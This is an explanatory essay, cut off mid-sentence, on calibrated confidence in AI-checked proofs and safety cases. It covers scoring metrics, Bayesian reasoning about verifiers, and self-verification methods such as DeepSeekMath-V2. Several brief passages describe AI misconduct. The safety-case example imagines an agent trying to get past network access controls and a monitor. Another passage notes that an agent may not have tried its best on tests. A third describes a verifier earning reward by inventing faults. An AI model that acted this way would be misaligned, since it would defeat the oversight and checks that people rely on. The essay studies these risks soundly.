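# How confident to be in proofs and safety arguments that AI systems check themselves

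## What it means to be calibrated about an argument

A forecaster is calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right. For example, when a calibrated weather service forecasts a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. AI systems now write mathematical proofs, or arguments that a piece of software or another AI system is safe, then check their own work and report their confidence in it as a similar percentage.

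Suppose a mathematician asks a language model to prove a conjecture. The model returns a forty-page proof, reports that it has checked it, and puts its confidence at 90%. A single proof either works or doesn't, so the 90% makes sense only as part of a record. If the model is calibrated, about nine in ten of the proofs it returns at 90% confidence should work. The record also has to come from problems like hers, because a model that meets this standard on textbook exercises may do far worse on open questions.

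For most of the history of mathematics, a mathematician could judge a proof by reading it, without relying on a stated confidence level. A few long proofs made this difficult. The Indian Express article *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the most efficient way to pack spheres. The proof combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculations, and after years of review the referees could not certify it as a whole.

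In 2026 AI systems began to produce many proofs of this kind. OpenAI ran about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours on the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down, and published a 166-page manuscript in September. Two weeks later, several mathematicians still found it virtually unreadable, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). An OpenAI proof about quantum physics, announced in October, is 1,147 pages long. In November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as 17 million lines of code. He says in Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* that it would be far too long for any human to check.

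Good writing is no longer much of a clue that an argument is correct. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, the mathematician Terence Tao observes that people could once recognize bad mathematicians by their bad writing, but that AI's answers "will always look convincing", whether they are right or wrong.

### Written proofs, formal proofs and safety cases

A written proof is a proof in ordinary mathematical language. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, we can write the numbers as 2m and 2n, where m and n are whole numbers. Their sum is 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), which is twice a whole number and therefore even. Readers fill in small steps without noticing, such as justifying why the 2 can be factored out. A forty-page proof leaves out many such steps, and any of them could be wrong.

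A formal proof leaves out nothing. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives the definition that goes back to David Hilbert: a list of formal statements in which every entry is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier entries, one of the form A and the other of the form "A implies B", which together yield B. Checking such a list takes no insight, so a program can do it. In practice people and AI systems write formal proofs in a proof assistant, which is software with its own logical language and a built-in checker. In Lean, the proof assistant behind all three of the 2026 results above, the fact about even numbers can look like this:

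```lean
theorem even_sum (a b m n : Int) (ha : a = 2 * m) (hb : b = 2 * n) :
    a + b = 2 * (m + n) := by
  rw [ha, hb, Int.mul_add]
```

Everything before `:=` states the theorem. In the last line, Lean proves it by replacing a with 2m and b with 2n, multiplying out the bracket, and finding the same expression on both sides.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a company might want to let an AI agent write code on its internal network. It might claim that the agent will cause no serious damage there over the next six months, because the agent lacks the skill to get past the network's access controls and because a monitoring system would catch it if it tried. The company could support the first reason with test results and the second with a staged attack. This evidence would not prove the claim, since the tests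 might have understated the agent's skill. People who build safety cases call a specific doubt like this a defeater.

### What the 90% could be about

The mathematician with the forty-page argument can hold four beliefs, with a different degree of confidence in each: that the conjecture is true, that the argument establishes it, that the person or system that checked the argument judged it correctly, and that the statement it proves is the one she cares about.

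Confidence in a conclusion can differ from confidence in the argument for it, as happened with Navier-Stokes. OpenAI published a Lean proof alongside its manuscript. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that, because the Lean code compiled, the community seems to have a consensus that the result is correct. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that in October a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the one in the paper. Hansen still thinks the code reflects a real solution, and OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two distinct proofs. A reader therefore has strong grounds for believing the conclusion but much weaker grounds for trusting the paper's 166-page argument, since the machine checked a different one. Confidence in a conclusion can reasonably exceed confidence in the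 argument for it, because a flawed argument can have a true conclusion, but it should never be lower, because a sound argument guarantees its conclusion.

The belief about checking concerns the verifier, which is the model, person or program that accepts or rejects an argument. Self-verification means that an AI system checks its own output, whether the same model does it or another instance of that model. The belief about checking rests on different evidence from the belief about the argument, even though a verifier that accepts a proof is correct exactly when the proof works. Someone can test a verifier on old proofs with known mistakes and learn how far to trust it without reading the new proof.

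Testing a verifier on arguments known to be wrong gives its false acceptance rate, the share of wrong arguments that it accepts. This is easy to confuse with the share of accepted arguments that are wrong, which is what someone relying on the verifier wants to know. Suppose a verifier accepts every right proof and 20% of wrong ones. If a model submits 100 proofs and half are wrong, the verifier accepts 50 right proofs and 10 wrong ones, so one accepted proof in six is wrong. If 90 of the 100 are wrong, it accepts 10 right proofs and 18 wrong ones, so nearly two thirds of the accepted proofs are wrong. The verifier is equally good in both cases, but more of the accepted proofs are wrong in the second because more of the submitted proofs were.

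A proof can pass every mechanical check without proving the claim that matters. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's guide for people who announce a Lean proof, warns that it is very easy to define a complicated-looking statement and name it `TheRiemannHypothesis` when it is not the Riemann hypothesis.

Honest mismatches between a theorem and the problem it is meant to solve are harder to settle. OpenAI's 1,147-page proof concerns whether Yang-Mills theory, the equations physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces, has a firm mathematical footing. Five physicists confirmed that the Lean version of the proof corresponded to the problem, but said "we do not claim to fully understand" the pages themselves, Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a hostile blog post, objects that OpenAI proved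 only a weak form of existence. The official description of the Millennium Prize problem excludes that form unless the solver also establishes further properties of the theory. This objection would stand even if every line of the proof were correct. Yet Edward Witten, who helped to formulate the official problem, calls the proof a "very important milestone". A theorem can fall short of the prize question and still be worth having, so this fourth belief depends on what somebody wants the theorem for. Similarly, a sound safety case for using an agent on one company's network does not justify releasing it to the public.

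### Measuring calibration and discrimination

Scoring a forecaster requires a list of forecasts and their outcomes. Here, the forecast $p_i$ is a model's probability that proof $i$ works, and the outcome $y_i$ is 1 if the proof works and 0 if it doesn't. The model is perfectly calibrated if, for every probability $c$ it gives, a fraction $c$ of the proofs with $p_i = c$ work.

Discrimination is the ability to score correct proofs higher than incorrect ones, regardless of the scores' actual values. The table shows the forecasts of three invented models for ten invented proofs, six correct and four incorrect.

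| Proof | Works? | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 2 | yes | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 3 | yes | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 4 | yes | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 5 | no | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.85 |
| 6 | yes | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 7 | yes | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 8 | no | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.85 |
| 9 | no | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.85 |
| 10 | no | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.85 |

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, so lower is better:

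$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Model A's four successful forecasts of 0.9 each add a penalty of 0.01, and the failed one adds 0.81. Its two successful forecasts of 0.6 add 0.16 each, and the three failed ones add 0.36 each. The total over the ten forecasts is 2.25, which gives a Brier score of 0.225. A model that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 regardless of which proofs work. If a proof has a probability $q$ of working, a forecast of $p$ has an expected penalty of $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which is smallest at $p = q$, so a forecaster has no incentive to report a probability other than the one it believes.

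Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the forecasts into bands and averages the gap between confidence and success across them. Guo and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, took it over from earlier work by Naeini and colleagues. For yes-or-no outcomes the formula is:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b \rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of forecasts in band $b$, $\bar{p}_b$ is their average and $\bar{y}_b$ is the share that came true. With bands a tenth wide, Model A has five forecasts at 0.9, of which 80% came true, and five at 0.6, of which 40% came true. Its ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15.

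AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right proof has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{N_1 N_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\left(\mathbf{1}[p_i>p_j]+\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}[p_i=p_j]\right)$$

$N_1$ and $N_0$ are the numbers of right and wrong proofs, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Six right and four wrong proofs make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong proof. Model A ranks 12 pairs correctly, ties on 10 and gets 2 backwards. Ties count half, so its AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

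| | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.225 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| Model B | 0.240 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Model C | 0.291 | 0.37 | 1.00 |

Model B gives every proof 0.6, and 60% of them work, so it is perfectly calibrated but can't help tell good proofs from bad. Model C scores every right proof above every wrong one, but it gives 0.85 to proofs that all fail. A mathematician with time to read four of the ten proofs would want Model C, because its four lowest scores go to the four broken proofs. But if she relied on one of the ten without reading it, a score of 0.85 could lead her into a serious mistake. Anyone who knows Model C's record can correct for this by reading 0.95 as "works" and 0.85 as "fails". Model B's scores can't be turned into a ranking, because they are all the same. Real forecasts can resemble Model C's. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can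 Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) found that a model's forecasts of its own success on open conjectures were far too high but still informative as a ranking.

The Brier score mixes the two qualities. When all the forecasts within a band are equal, it splits exactly:

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\bar{p}_b-\bar{y}_b)^2 \;-\; \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\bar{y}_b-\bar{y})^2 \;+\; \bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$$

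The first sum penalizes miscalibration. The second, which is subtracted, rewards sorting the proofs into bands with different success rates. The last term depends only on $\bar{y}$, the overall share of proofs that work. Model A's score is 0.025 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.225. Model C ranks the proofs perfectly and gets the largest possible reward, 0.24, but its miscalibration penalty is 0.2905, so its Brier score is worse than that of a model that can't rank at all.

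A weakness of ECE is that it depends on how the bands are chosen. If all of Model C's forecasts go into a single band from 0.8 to 1, its average confidence is 0.91 and its success rate is 0.6, so its ECE falls from 0.37 to 0.31 even though no forecast has changed. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that averaging within bands can also hide an outlier, so one wildly wrong forecast may barely change the ECE.

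All of these scores depend on what counts as an outcome of 1. Suppose nine of the ten theorems in the table are true, but only six of the proofs work, and a model outputs 90% every time. Its ECE is zero if the 90% is the probability that the theorem is true, and 0.3 if it is the probability that the proof works. A developer could publish either figure as evidence about the model's calibration, so the mathematician needs to know which of her four beliefs the figure applies to.

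She also needs a long record. If a calibrated model gives each of five proofs a 90% chance of being correct, at least one will fail about 41% of the time, so Model A's single failure at 0.9 is very weak evidence of overconfidence. With a hundred proofs at 90%, a calibrated model would have 80 or fewer successes less than one time in a hundred, so a result that low would be much stronger evidence. Proofs can provide a record that long, at least where someone eventually finds out which ones were wrong. Safety cases provide far fewer outcomes to count. If a safety case puts the chance of a serious accident at one in a thousand per year, several years without one are likely whether the true figure is one in a thousand or one in fifty.

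## Allowing for the chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose a safety case puts the chance of a serious accident at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound, and a reader has to allow for the chance that it isn't. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives a simple formula for doing so.

Let X mean that the disaster happens, and A that the argument against it is sound. The argument is either sound or unsound, so the probability of X is the sum over the two cases:

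$$P(X) = P(X \text{ and } A) + P(X \text{ and not } A)$$

The probability that two things both hold is the probability of one of them, times the probability of the other given the first. Applying this to each case gives:

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

The safety case supplies only P(X | A), which here is one in a billion. Suppose the argument looks very solid and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Suppose also that a disaster is unlikely even if the argument is flawed, again with a chance of 1 in 1,000. Then:

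$$P(X) = 10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6}$$

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the case where the argument is flawed. Doubt about an argument could also lower an estimate, but almost any other figure is higher than one in a billion. The correction hardly matters for ordinary risks, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%.

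Ord and colleagues used retraction rates to roughly estimate P(not A). Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research. A statistical model suggests that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if they all received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious flaws is probably higher.

Their main test case is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, and they conclude that its safety report should not be the final word, partly because of what happened with an earlier accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Some people worried that the earlier collider might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of the same. An influential 1999 analysis put the chance below two in a billion per year, on the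 grounds that natural collisions of the same kind had not destroyed the stars and planets we see. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in this reasoning. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument and put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the experts' conclusion may well have been right even though they had relied on a flawed argument.

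An even smaller number appears in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below $10^{-40}$ when speaking about the risk of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. No argument about untested physics is reliable enough for a reader to adopt such a low probability.

Ord and colleagues say an argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the relevant theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Similarly, a company may calculate correctly from an AI agent's test results but wrongly assume that the agent tried its best. A proof in pure mathematics doesn't depend on a model of the world, which is one reason to trust it more.

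The formula also works for proofs. If X means that a theorem is false, then P(X | A) is zero, because a sound proof can't have a false conclusion. That leaves:

$$P(\text{theorem false}) = P(\text{theorem false} \mid \text{proof flawed})\,P(\text{proof flawed})$$

So the mathematician needs to know how often proofs like hers are flawed, and how often a flawed proof has a false conclusion.

### Errors over many steps

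A long proof gives its author many chances to make a mistake. If each of n steps has a chance ε of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is close to $e^{-n\varepsilon}$ when ε is small.

| Reliability per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
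| 99.999% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A proof ten times as long must have a tenth as many errors per step to be equally reliable. Even a short argument can be too unreliable to support a claim that a risk is tiny. The 1999 collider analysis needed about 30 steps, and Ord and colleagues calculate that a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give the argument a 0.3% chance of being flawed. That is more than a million times the risk it was supposed to bound.

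These figures are often too pessimistic, because they give the chance that a proof has no errors at all. Suppose the author could repair nine in ten errors without changing the theorem. If each step is 99.9% reliable, a 1,000-step proof has a 37% chance of containing no errors, but a 90% chance of containing none that the author couldn't repair. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has publicly corrected four substantive errors in his own papers, and he writes in *More Wrong Things I Said in Papers* that none of them affected the papers' main messages.

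A safety case can also support the same conclusion with more than one argument. If two arguments each have a 10% chance of failing, and they fail independently, both fail only 1% of the time. That chance is higher if they share a mistake. Physicists used this approach for the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any black holes it made would quickly evaporate, and that black holes that didn't evaporate would be dangerous only if they shed their electric charge in an implausible way. In case both arguments failed, they added that any black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

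Errors also tend to cluster in particular proofs. A careless author may make ten mistakes in one proof while a careful author makes none in the next, so more proofs are free of errors than the average error rate per step implies. But the calculation covers only the steps on the page, and a proof can overlook an entire case without containing a wrong step.

### How often human proofs are wrong

Nobody has a reliable error rate for published mathematics. The essayist Gwern collected the available evidence in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* and calls it anecdotal. Gwern's main finding is that flawed proofs of true theorems seem much more common than false theorems. Ralph Boas, a former executive editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, reportedly said that most new results in the papers it covered were true, but that the proofs were "perhaps half the time plain wrong".

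When German publishers prepared a collected edition of David Hilbert's papers, they found so many errors that they hired Olga Taussky-Todd to correct them. She worked on the papers for three years and fixed every mistake without major changes to the theorems, except in one paper. That paper claimed to prove the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets, and she couldn't fix the proof.

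Two other cases show the difference between a flawed proof and a false theorem. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough to color any map, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. The theorem is true, and others later proved it with the help of a computer. In 1908 Josip Plemelj published a solution to Hilbert's 21st problem, which concerns differential equations. It stood until 1989, when Andrei Bolibruch found a counterexample. Unlike work that relied on Kempe's theorem, work that relied on Plemelj's might have inherited a false result. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (Brent, 2021) discusses significant errors by prominent mathematicians, some of which went unnoticed for many years, and describes an error in a refereed journal that led at least one later author into further errors.

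Estimates of the overall error rate vary widely. Boas's is "half the time", Gwern attributes a guess of 1 in 333 to an acquaintance of the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, and another mathematician thinks far fewer than 1% of papers have serious flaws. These people may have been counting different things, since a gap that any expert could fill is a flaw only by some standards. If half of all proofs are flawed, but only one in fifty of those has a false conclusion, then 1% of theorems are false, though neither input comes from a systematic count. A bad proof of a true theorem can survive indefinitely because no counterexample exists, whereas finding one immediately exposes a false theorem. But a false theorem also passes for a true one until someone refutes it.

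AI systems have recently made larger surveys possible. Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, used one to check tens of thousands of mathematics papers. It reported errors in 3.6% of those in geometric topology, 9.6% in numerical analysis and 11.4% in dynamical systems. These figures are not very reliable. An earlier summary by Rivin gives 6.5% for geometric topology and no errors in 93 papers on category theory, while the later version gives 6.1% for category theory. In four of the seven papers by Leonhard Euler that the system flagged, its own attempt at a proof was also judged wrong.

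Rivin doesn't report how often the system flags correct papers, and that rate strongly affects how many of its flags are right. Suppose 5% of papers contain an error, and a checker catches 80% of those but flags 5% of the sound papers. It would then flag about 9% of all papers, and more than half of those flags would be wrong. The same caution applies to *To Err Is Human* (2025), an audit of 2,500 published AI papers in which a language model flagged potentially substantive mistakes in 24% to 36% of them, depending on the venue.

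Flawed human proofs often have true conclusions, perhaps because mathematicians mostly try to prove things they already have good reason to believe. An AI system that could write a plausible proof of any statement it was given would lose this protection. Risk assessment may lack it too. Anders Sandberg, whom Gwern quotes, suspects that mathematicians' sense of what is true is limited to their own field, and he sees no equivalent among people who assess risks.

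### What one passed check is worth

Bayes' rule gives the general form of the earlier calculation with 100 submitted proofs. Suppose 10% of a model's candidate proofs are correct, and a verifier accepts 95% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. The probability that an accepted proof is correct is then:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.10}{0.95 \times 0.10 + 0.20 \times 0.90} = \frac{0.095}{0.275} \approx 0.35$$

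The numerator is the share of all candidates that are correct and accepted, and the denominator is the share that the verifier accepts, whether correct or not. Acceptance raises the mathematician's confidence from 10% to about 35%, so she should still expect the proof to be wrong. Rejection is stronger evidence than acceptance, since the verifier rarely rejects a correct proof and so only 0.7% of rejected proofs are correct.

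The calculation is easier in odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

$$\text{odds after acceptance} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{accepted} \mid \text{correct})}{P(\text{accepted} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

Here the odds that a proof is correct start at 1 to 9, and acceptance multiplies them by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. Even if the verifier accepted every correct proof, the multiplier would only rise to 5, because it cannot exceed one divided by the false acceptance rate. A developer who wants a passed check to be much stronger evidence has to lower that rate.

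The starting odds matter just as much, especially for a famous open problem. Gwern quotes Tom Hales's remark that people published more than a thousand false proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem between 1908 and 1912 alone. Someone who received one of those proofs should have begun with a probability well below 1 in 1,000. This table shows how likely an accepted proof is to be correct, assuming that the verifier always accepts 95% of correct proofs:

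| Candidates that are correct | Verifier accepts 20% of wrong proofs | Accepts 1% | Accepts 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 10% | 35% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 5% | 49% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 9% | 90% |

A verifier that is good enough for checking homework proofs may be almost useless for checking a proof of a famous conjecture. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a similar example in *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*. If a claim starts with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being true, evidence that is a hundred times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false raises that chance to only about 1 in 100.

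The starting probability that a proof is correct should come from its author's record on problems of similar difficulty. It should be higher for a proof by an AI system that has already solved several open problems than for a stranger's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The system's own forecast is a poor substitute for that record, given how overconfident Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues found a model about open conjectures.

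These are probabilities that the proof works, and the theorem can be much more likely to be true than that. Suppose the mathematician thinks the conjecture has an 80% chance of being true even if this proof is flawed. If the proof has a 35% chance of working once the verifier accepts it, her confidence in the theorem should be 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.8, or 87%. Most of that comes from what she already believed about the conjecture.

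### Checking the checks

The verifier's 20% false acceptance rate is an estimate, and whoever measured it may have made a mistake. Someone could check the measurement, but that check could also be wrong. David Hume raised this problem in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He grants that the rules of mathematics are certain, but points out that the people who apply them are fallible. He concludes that we have to judge each piece of reasoning in light of how often our reasoning has failed before, and so "all knowledge degenerates into probability".

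Hume then applies the same doubt to our judgment of our own reliability, then to our judgment of that judgment, and so on. He thinks each new doubt reduces the remaining confidence. As *Probability and Skepticism About Reason in Hume's Treatise* explains, the apparent result is "a total extinction of belief and evidence".

The argument's weak point is its claim that every new doubt must lower confidence. Suppose the mathematician thinks her checking is right 99% of the time, but on reflection decides that the true figure is equally likely to be 98% or 100%. The average is still 99%, so she has no reason to become less confident in the result. She would have one only if she learned that she tends to overrate her checking.

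Even if each doubt did lower her confidence, it needn't fall to zero. If successive checks were 99%, 99.9%, 99.99% reliable and so on, the product would approach about 98.9%. Hume's conclusion requires the later doubts to stay large. A failed check also doesn't make the theorem false. If every round of doubt had the same chance of sending her back to what she believed before she read the proof, her confidence would drift toward that earlier belief, not toward zero. She would still lose everything she had learned from the proof, so this last reply only limits the loss.

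Hume observes that people keep their beliefs despite his argument, and he uses this to argue that belief rests more on custom than on reasoning. Nelson (2024), in *Hume's "Of scepticism with regard to reason" and the Degeneration of Knowledge*, calls the first step of Hume's argument compelling for knowledge reached by demonstration, but notes that commentators disagree about whether it extends to what we grasp by intuition.

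### Confidence inside and outside an argument

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Infinite Certainty*, says that being 99.99% confident in a claim means being able to make 10,000 independent statements with the same confidence and be wrong about once. He allows that someone might manage this for statements like "2 + 2 = 4", but doubts that anyone could for statements like "53 is a prime number".

Yudkowsky's example comes from a chat log that de Blanc (2008) published in *Infinite Certainty*. One person bet $100 that he could tell which numbers were prime, answered correctly for a while, and then accepted 51 as prime, although it is 3 × 17. This shows how people get careless over a long series of questions, but it isn't strong evidence about 53. Checking that 2, 3, 5 and 7 don't divide 53 is enough to confirm that it is prime, and a person who has just done that carefully has better grounds than a tired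 person answering from memory. The 10,000 statements in his test should therefore be ones that received equally careful checks.

People are wrong far more often than their stated confidence implies. Scott Alexander's *Probability and Predictions* describes experiments with true-or-false trivia questions. People who said they were 99% sure were wrong about 20% of the time, and people who put their chance of error at one in a million were wrong about 5% of the time. Trivia questions aren't proofs, but the results show that a stated one-in-a-million chance of error can be far too low.

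Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, applies this to predictions from a model. If an election model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, that figure is the confidence inside the argument. The confidence outside it has to allow for bugs in the program, bad assumptions and the possibility that someone published the numbers the wrong way round, each of which is more likely than one in a billion.

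Alexander concludes that an argument with a 99% chance of being sound can reduce the probability of the claim it argues against by at most a factor of about 100. This follows from the formula of Ord and colleagues. There is a 1% chance that the argument is unsound, and in that case the reader goes back to her original probability, so at least 1% of that probability remains. For a mathematical theorem, the confidence inside the proof is 100%, so all the remaining doubt is about whether someone made a mistake.

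Very small probabilities can still be reasonable. If a billion people enter a lottery, Bob's chance of winning is one in a billion, and suspecting that the lottery is rigged doesn't change this unless there is some reason to think it is rigged in Bob's favor. His chance is low because he has so many equal competitors, not because an argument lowered a much higher probability.

A common objection is that there is no principled way to decide how much outside doubt to add. In a discussion under Alexander's essay titled *I've got to admit I disagree with a lot of Advancing Certainty*, the blogger komponisto complained that others had talked him out of an estimate of 0.001 in a disputed criminal case because the number felt too confident, though they had found nothing wrong with his reasoning. In his own essay, *Advancing Certainty*, he argues that better methods should make us more confident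 over time. Lord Kelvin badly underestimated the age of the Earth because he didn't know about radioactive heating, but modern physicists can learn from his mistake. Alexander replied that modern physicists belong in the same class as earlier scientists, who also studied their predecessors' mistakes and still made new ones.

Their disagreement is about which track record to use, and the choice can greatly change the estimate. The forty-page proof belongs to the class of papers in its field, of which perhaps a few percent contain serious errors. It also belongs to the class of claimed solutions to open problems, nearly all of which might be wrong, and to the class of proofs that a particular verifier has accepted. Each class gives a different P(not A), and probability theory alone can't determine which is right.

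The objection is correct about this, but it is weaker against the claim that the original number is too low. In the one-in-a-billion example, if both of the guessed numbers could be anything from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the total runs from roughly 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10,000. Every value in that range is at least ten times the original estimate, so a reader can reject the estimate with some confidence even with very little idea of what should replace it. To narrow the range, researchers need a record of similar arguments whose flaws people eventually found. For an AI verifier, they can build part of that record deliberately by measuring its false acceptance rate.

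## How AI systems check their own written proofs

A written proof leaves out too much for a program to check mechanically, so an AI system checking its own proof has to read and judge it as a human referee would. In the simplest method, the user asks the model to reread the proof in the same conversation, with all its earlier reasoning still in view. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) found that rereading without outside feedback rarely helped the models of the time and sometimes made their answers worse.

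Newer models often recheck their work without being prompted, but *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses in which most of these rechecks had little effect on the final answer. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in a proof-writing model built for the Chinese company DeepSeek. When the model wrote a proof and assessed it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier could easily find flaws.

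Since 2023, developers have started training models specifically to check. Practice at solving problems doesn't reliably teach this skill. Chen and colleagues trained three small models either to solve math problems or only to judge whether their own solutions were right, then tested them as judges of another model's solutions. Practice at solving left the smallest model's accuracy as a judge at about 46%, while practice at judging raised it to 62%. In the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, the two kinds of training did almost equally well (68.8% and 69.5%), so the advantage of practice at judging may not carry over to much larger models.

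A fresh instance of the model can also act as referee. It is given only the problem, the finished proof and some grading instructions, so the reasoning that led to a mistake can't mislead it, though it may miss the same errors as the instance that wrote the proof. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways such referees fail. Sometimes the referee repeats the flawed step and approves it. At other times it notices a gap, fills it with its own argument, and passes the proof as if that argument had been there. One of the paper's prompts makes use of this second habit by asking the model to repair the proof, then to reject it if the repair took any real work.

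### Producing a right answer and recognizing it

A model that makes several attempts at a problem can score them and submit the one it rates highest. How well this works depends on how accurately it scores them. Jain's *The Self-Verification Cliff* tested this on 86 problems from the AIME, an American math contest whose answers are all whole numbers, with eight attempts at each problem. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one right answer on 47 problems (54.7%) but picked a right one on only 36 (41.9%). Jain calculates that the model achieved 36% of the improvement possible with perfect selection, which implies that a single attempt was right about 35% of the time. Gemini-3.5-flash achieved 43% of the possible improvement.

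Jain also reports that the stronger of the two models had the larger gap between what it could produce and what it could pick out, but a comparison of only two models is suggestive at best. A stronger outside verifier improved selection by 3.5 percentage points and a weaker one worsened it by 2.3. These results are also suggestive at best, since on 86 problems they amount to differences of three problems and two problems.

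These results go against the intuition that checking is easier than solving. A sudoku, for example, takes much less work to check than to solve. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* attributes the belief that models can critique their own work to a classical argument of this kind from computational complexity theory, but argues that it is irrelevant to language models to the extent that they retrieve approximate matches from their training data. A simpler objection is that a forty-page written proof, unlike a sudoku, doesn't come with a short list of rules that settles whether it is right. Kakade, Foster and Ghai treat the question as empirical. They define a generation-verification gap for each model and find that it largely governs how much a model can improve by filtering its own outputs and training on what is left.

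In both DeepSeekMath-V2 and Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia, a model writes a proof, a verifier lists its faults, and the model revises it until the verifier finds no more faults or the system runs out of attempts. Revision can fix real mistakes, but it also gives a wrong proof more chances to pass. Suppose the verifier accepts 20% of wrong proofs, and the model makes ten wrong attempts at a problem it can't solve. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that at least one attempt passes is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. A mathematician who receives a proof from such a loop should therefore ask how many attempts came before it.

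### DeepSeekMath-V2

Shao and colleagues began with the verifier. They collected 17,503 contest problems, generated proofs for them, and had mathematicians grade a sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound argument with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or gap got 0. The verifier learned to read a problem and a proof, list any faults, and predict the grade. If it predicted $s'$ and the experts' grade was $s$, its reward was:

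$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - \lvert s' - s \rvert$$

A verifier can earn this reward in full by giving a bad proof a 0 and then listing faults that don't exist. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on experts' assessments of the verifier's reports. It checks whether the reported faults are real and whether they justify the grade. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The meta-verifier's average score for the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted grades stayed as accurate as before.

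Next came the generator, the model that writes proofs. It has to follow each proof $Y$ with an assessment $Z$ of its own work, in the same format that the verifier uses. Its reward is:

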